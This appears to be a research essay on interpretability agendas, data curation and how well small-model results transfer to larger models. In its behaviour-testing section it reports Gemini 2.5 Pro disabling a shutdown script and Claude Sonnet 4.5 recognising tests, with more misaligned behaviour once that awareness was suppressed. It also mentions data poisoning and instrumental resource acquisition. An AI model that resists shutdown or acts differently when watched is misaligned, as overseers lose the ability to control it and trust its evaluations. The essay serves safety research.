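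*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the fullest statement from Google DeepMind's team, asks for work that produces results within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five. It warns that researchers who use toy models or tiny language models may be "studying weird quirks that will not generalise", and holds such projects to a higher standard. The sorting networks illustrate this danger, because they switched mechanisms when researchers made them wider. Researchers discovered the switch only by comparing networks of different widths, so the same worry is also a reason to run more experiments across model sizes.

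In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team comes closer to Timaeus's position. The team says training drives most of a model's safety properties, and it is most optimistic about methods that nudge a model towards one solution over another. The bracket experiment did this by changing the data. The team would rather alter a model's internal activity during training, but it treats "just get better data" as an extremely strong baseline that any such method has to beat. It would also welcome singular learning theory if it produced a method that verifiably worked. The two groups seem to want similar things, and differ mainly over how soon researchers should have to show that their work is useful on real models.

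A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding practical benefits steers people away from important science. The team accepts that part of the field should do open-ended research, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. The proposed experiments largely avoid this dispute because they test predictions published in advance, and the team counts a successful prediction as evidence of progress if what it predicts matters for safety. Whether it does depends on what developers would do differently once they had the answer.

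### What each answer would change

The table sets out three possible answers and what a developer should do in each case.

| Finding | Data curation | Monitoring during training | Small models in safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms converge whatever the data | Choose data for performance and deal with unwanted mechanisms by other means | Look for the same known mechanisms in every run | Use them to learn what large models will contain |
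| Data control mechanisms reliably | Treat the choice of data as the main safety measure | Check that the intended mechanism is forming, and change the data if not | Use them to choose data, after checking that the effect holds across sizes |
| Data control only what the training objective leaves undecided | Find rules that fit the data equally well, and add examples that separate them | Test checkpoints on inputs where those rules disagree | Use them to find such rules and estimate how often each one wins |

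Convergence would be bad news if the shared mechanism were dangerous. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss the long-standing concern that some strategies, such as acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal. If models learned these strategies from any realistic dataset, filtering the data would at best delay them, and developers would have to rely on post-training and safeguards around the finished model. But those safeguards would probably work for other companies' models too, since those models would all contain the same mechanism.

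If data controlled mechanisms reliably, mistakes in the data would be more dangerous. A missing dataset or text that an outsider had planted on the web could change how a model works. Developers would need to track what went into each run as carefully as they now track performance.

Reward models are an example of how the third answer would affect data curation. When the better response is also the longer one, "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the long answer" give the same result, so adding more pairs of that kind can't separate the two rules. A developer would do better to look for pairs in which the better response is shorter. Wang and colleagues describe another team that selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million to make reward models less sensitive to style. A developer who knew which rules the data failed to separate might achieve the same with far fewer pairs. The results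 on copying and brackets fit the third answer best, although nobody has tested it in a frontier run.

### Whether developers could just test behaviour

Developers could ignore mechanisms and test what each model does, which often works. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with two founders of Timaeus, recounts that Anthropic accidentally left a safety dataset out of Claude 4's training. The model then followed harmful instructions from the businesses or developers deploying it. The host suggests that monitoring during training might catch such a problem earlier, but Anthropic found this one with ordinary behaviour tests and fixed it.

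Google DeepMind had a similar success with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without needing to examine the model's internal activity. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures a day for a model that handles 100 million requests a day. The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use.

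Models can also recognise tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. When researchers altered its internal activity to suppress this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The alteration itself could have caused the increase, though Google DeepMind doesn't think it did.

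The results of behaviour tests also apply only to the model tested. A developer who doesn't know how much mechanisms vary between seeds can't assume that the next run of the same recipe will pass. So testing can replace research on mechanisms when a problem is easy to provoke and fix, but not when it is rare, hidden or likely to return in the next model.

### Cheaper experiments and a moving frontier

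Google DeepMind says AI agents already carry out some interpretability investigations. Agents could make the experiments much cheaper. The ladder of model sizes would take about 52,000 processor-hours, or roughly $100,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. If researchers' time cost another $600,000 and agents did 90% of the researchers' work at negligible cost, the total would fall from $700,000 to $160,000. But branching a frontier run for 1% of its length would cost about $7 million in computation at the same hourly rate, and automation would hardly reduce that.

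Automation will therefore probably produce many more results from small models without a matching increase from frontier runs. This makes it more urgent to know which small-model results transfer.

Results also lose value while researchers wait for them. If the computation used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, and each step of the ladder multiplies computation by four, the frontier moves about 1.2 steps further away each year. By the end of a three-year study, researchers would have to extrapolate across about three and a half more steps than at the start.

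A result can influence pretraining only if it arrives before the developer finalizes the data mixture, but there is more time to influence later stages. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about aligned AI by adding them after pretraining, so a finding that came too late for one stage might still help in the next. The ladder could plausibly produce results within a year, well inside the two to five years that the pragmatists care about most. A general theory of training is much less likely to arrive that soon.

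This favours funding the ladder now and deciding about frontier branches after seeing its results. If the data no longer affect which bracket rule wins in models with 4 billion parameters, a frontier developer would have little reason to pay for a branch. If the effect holds at every size tested, it would be reasonable to spend 1% of the cost of a training run to find out whether it also holds at the frontier.
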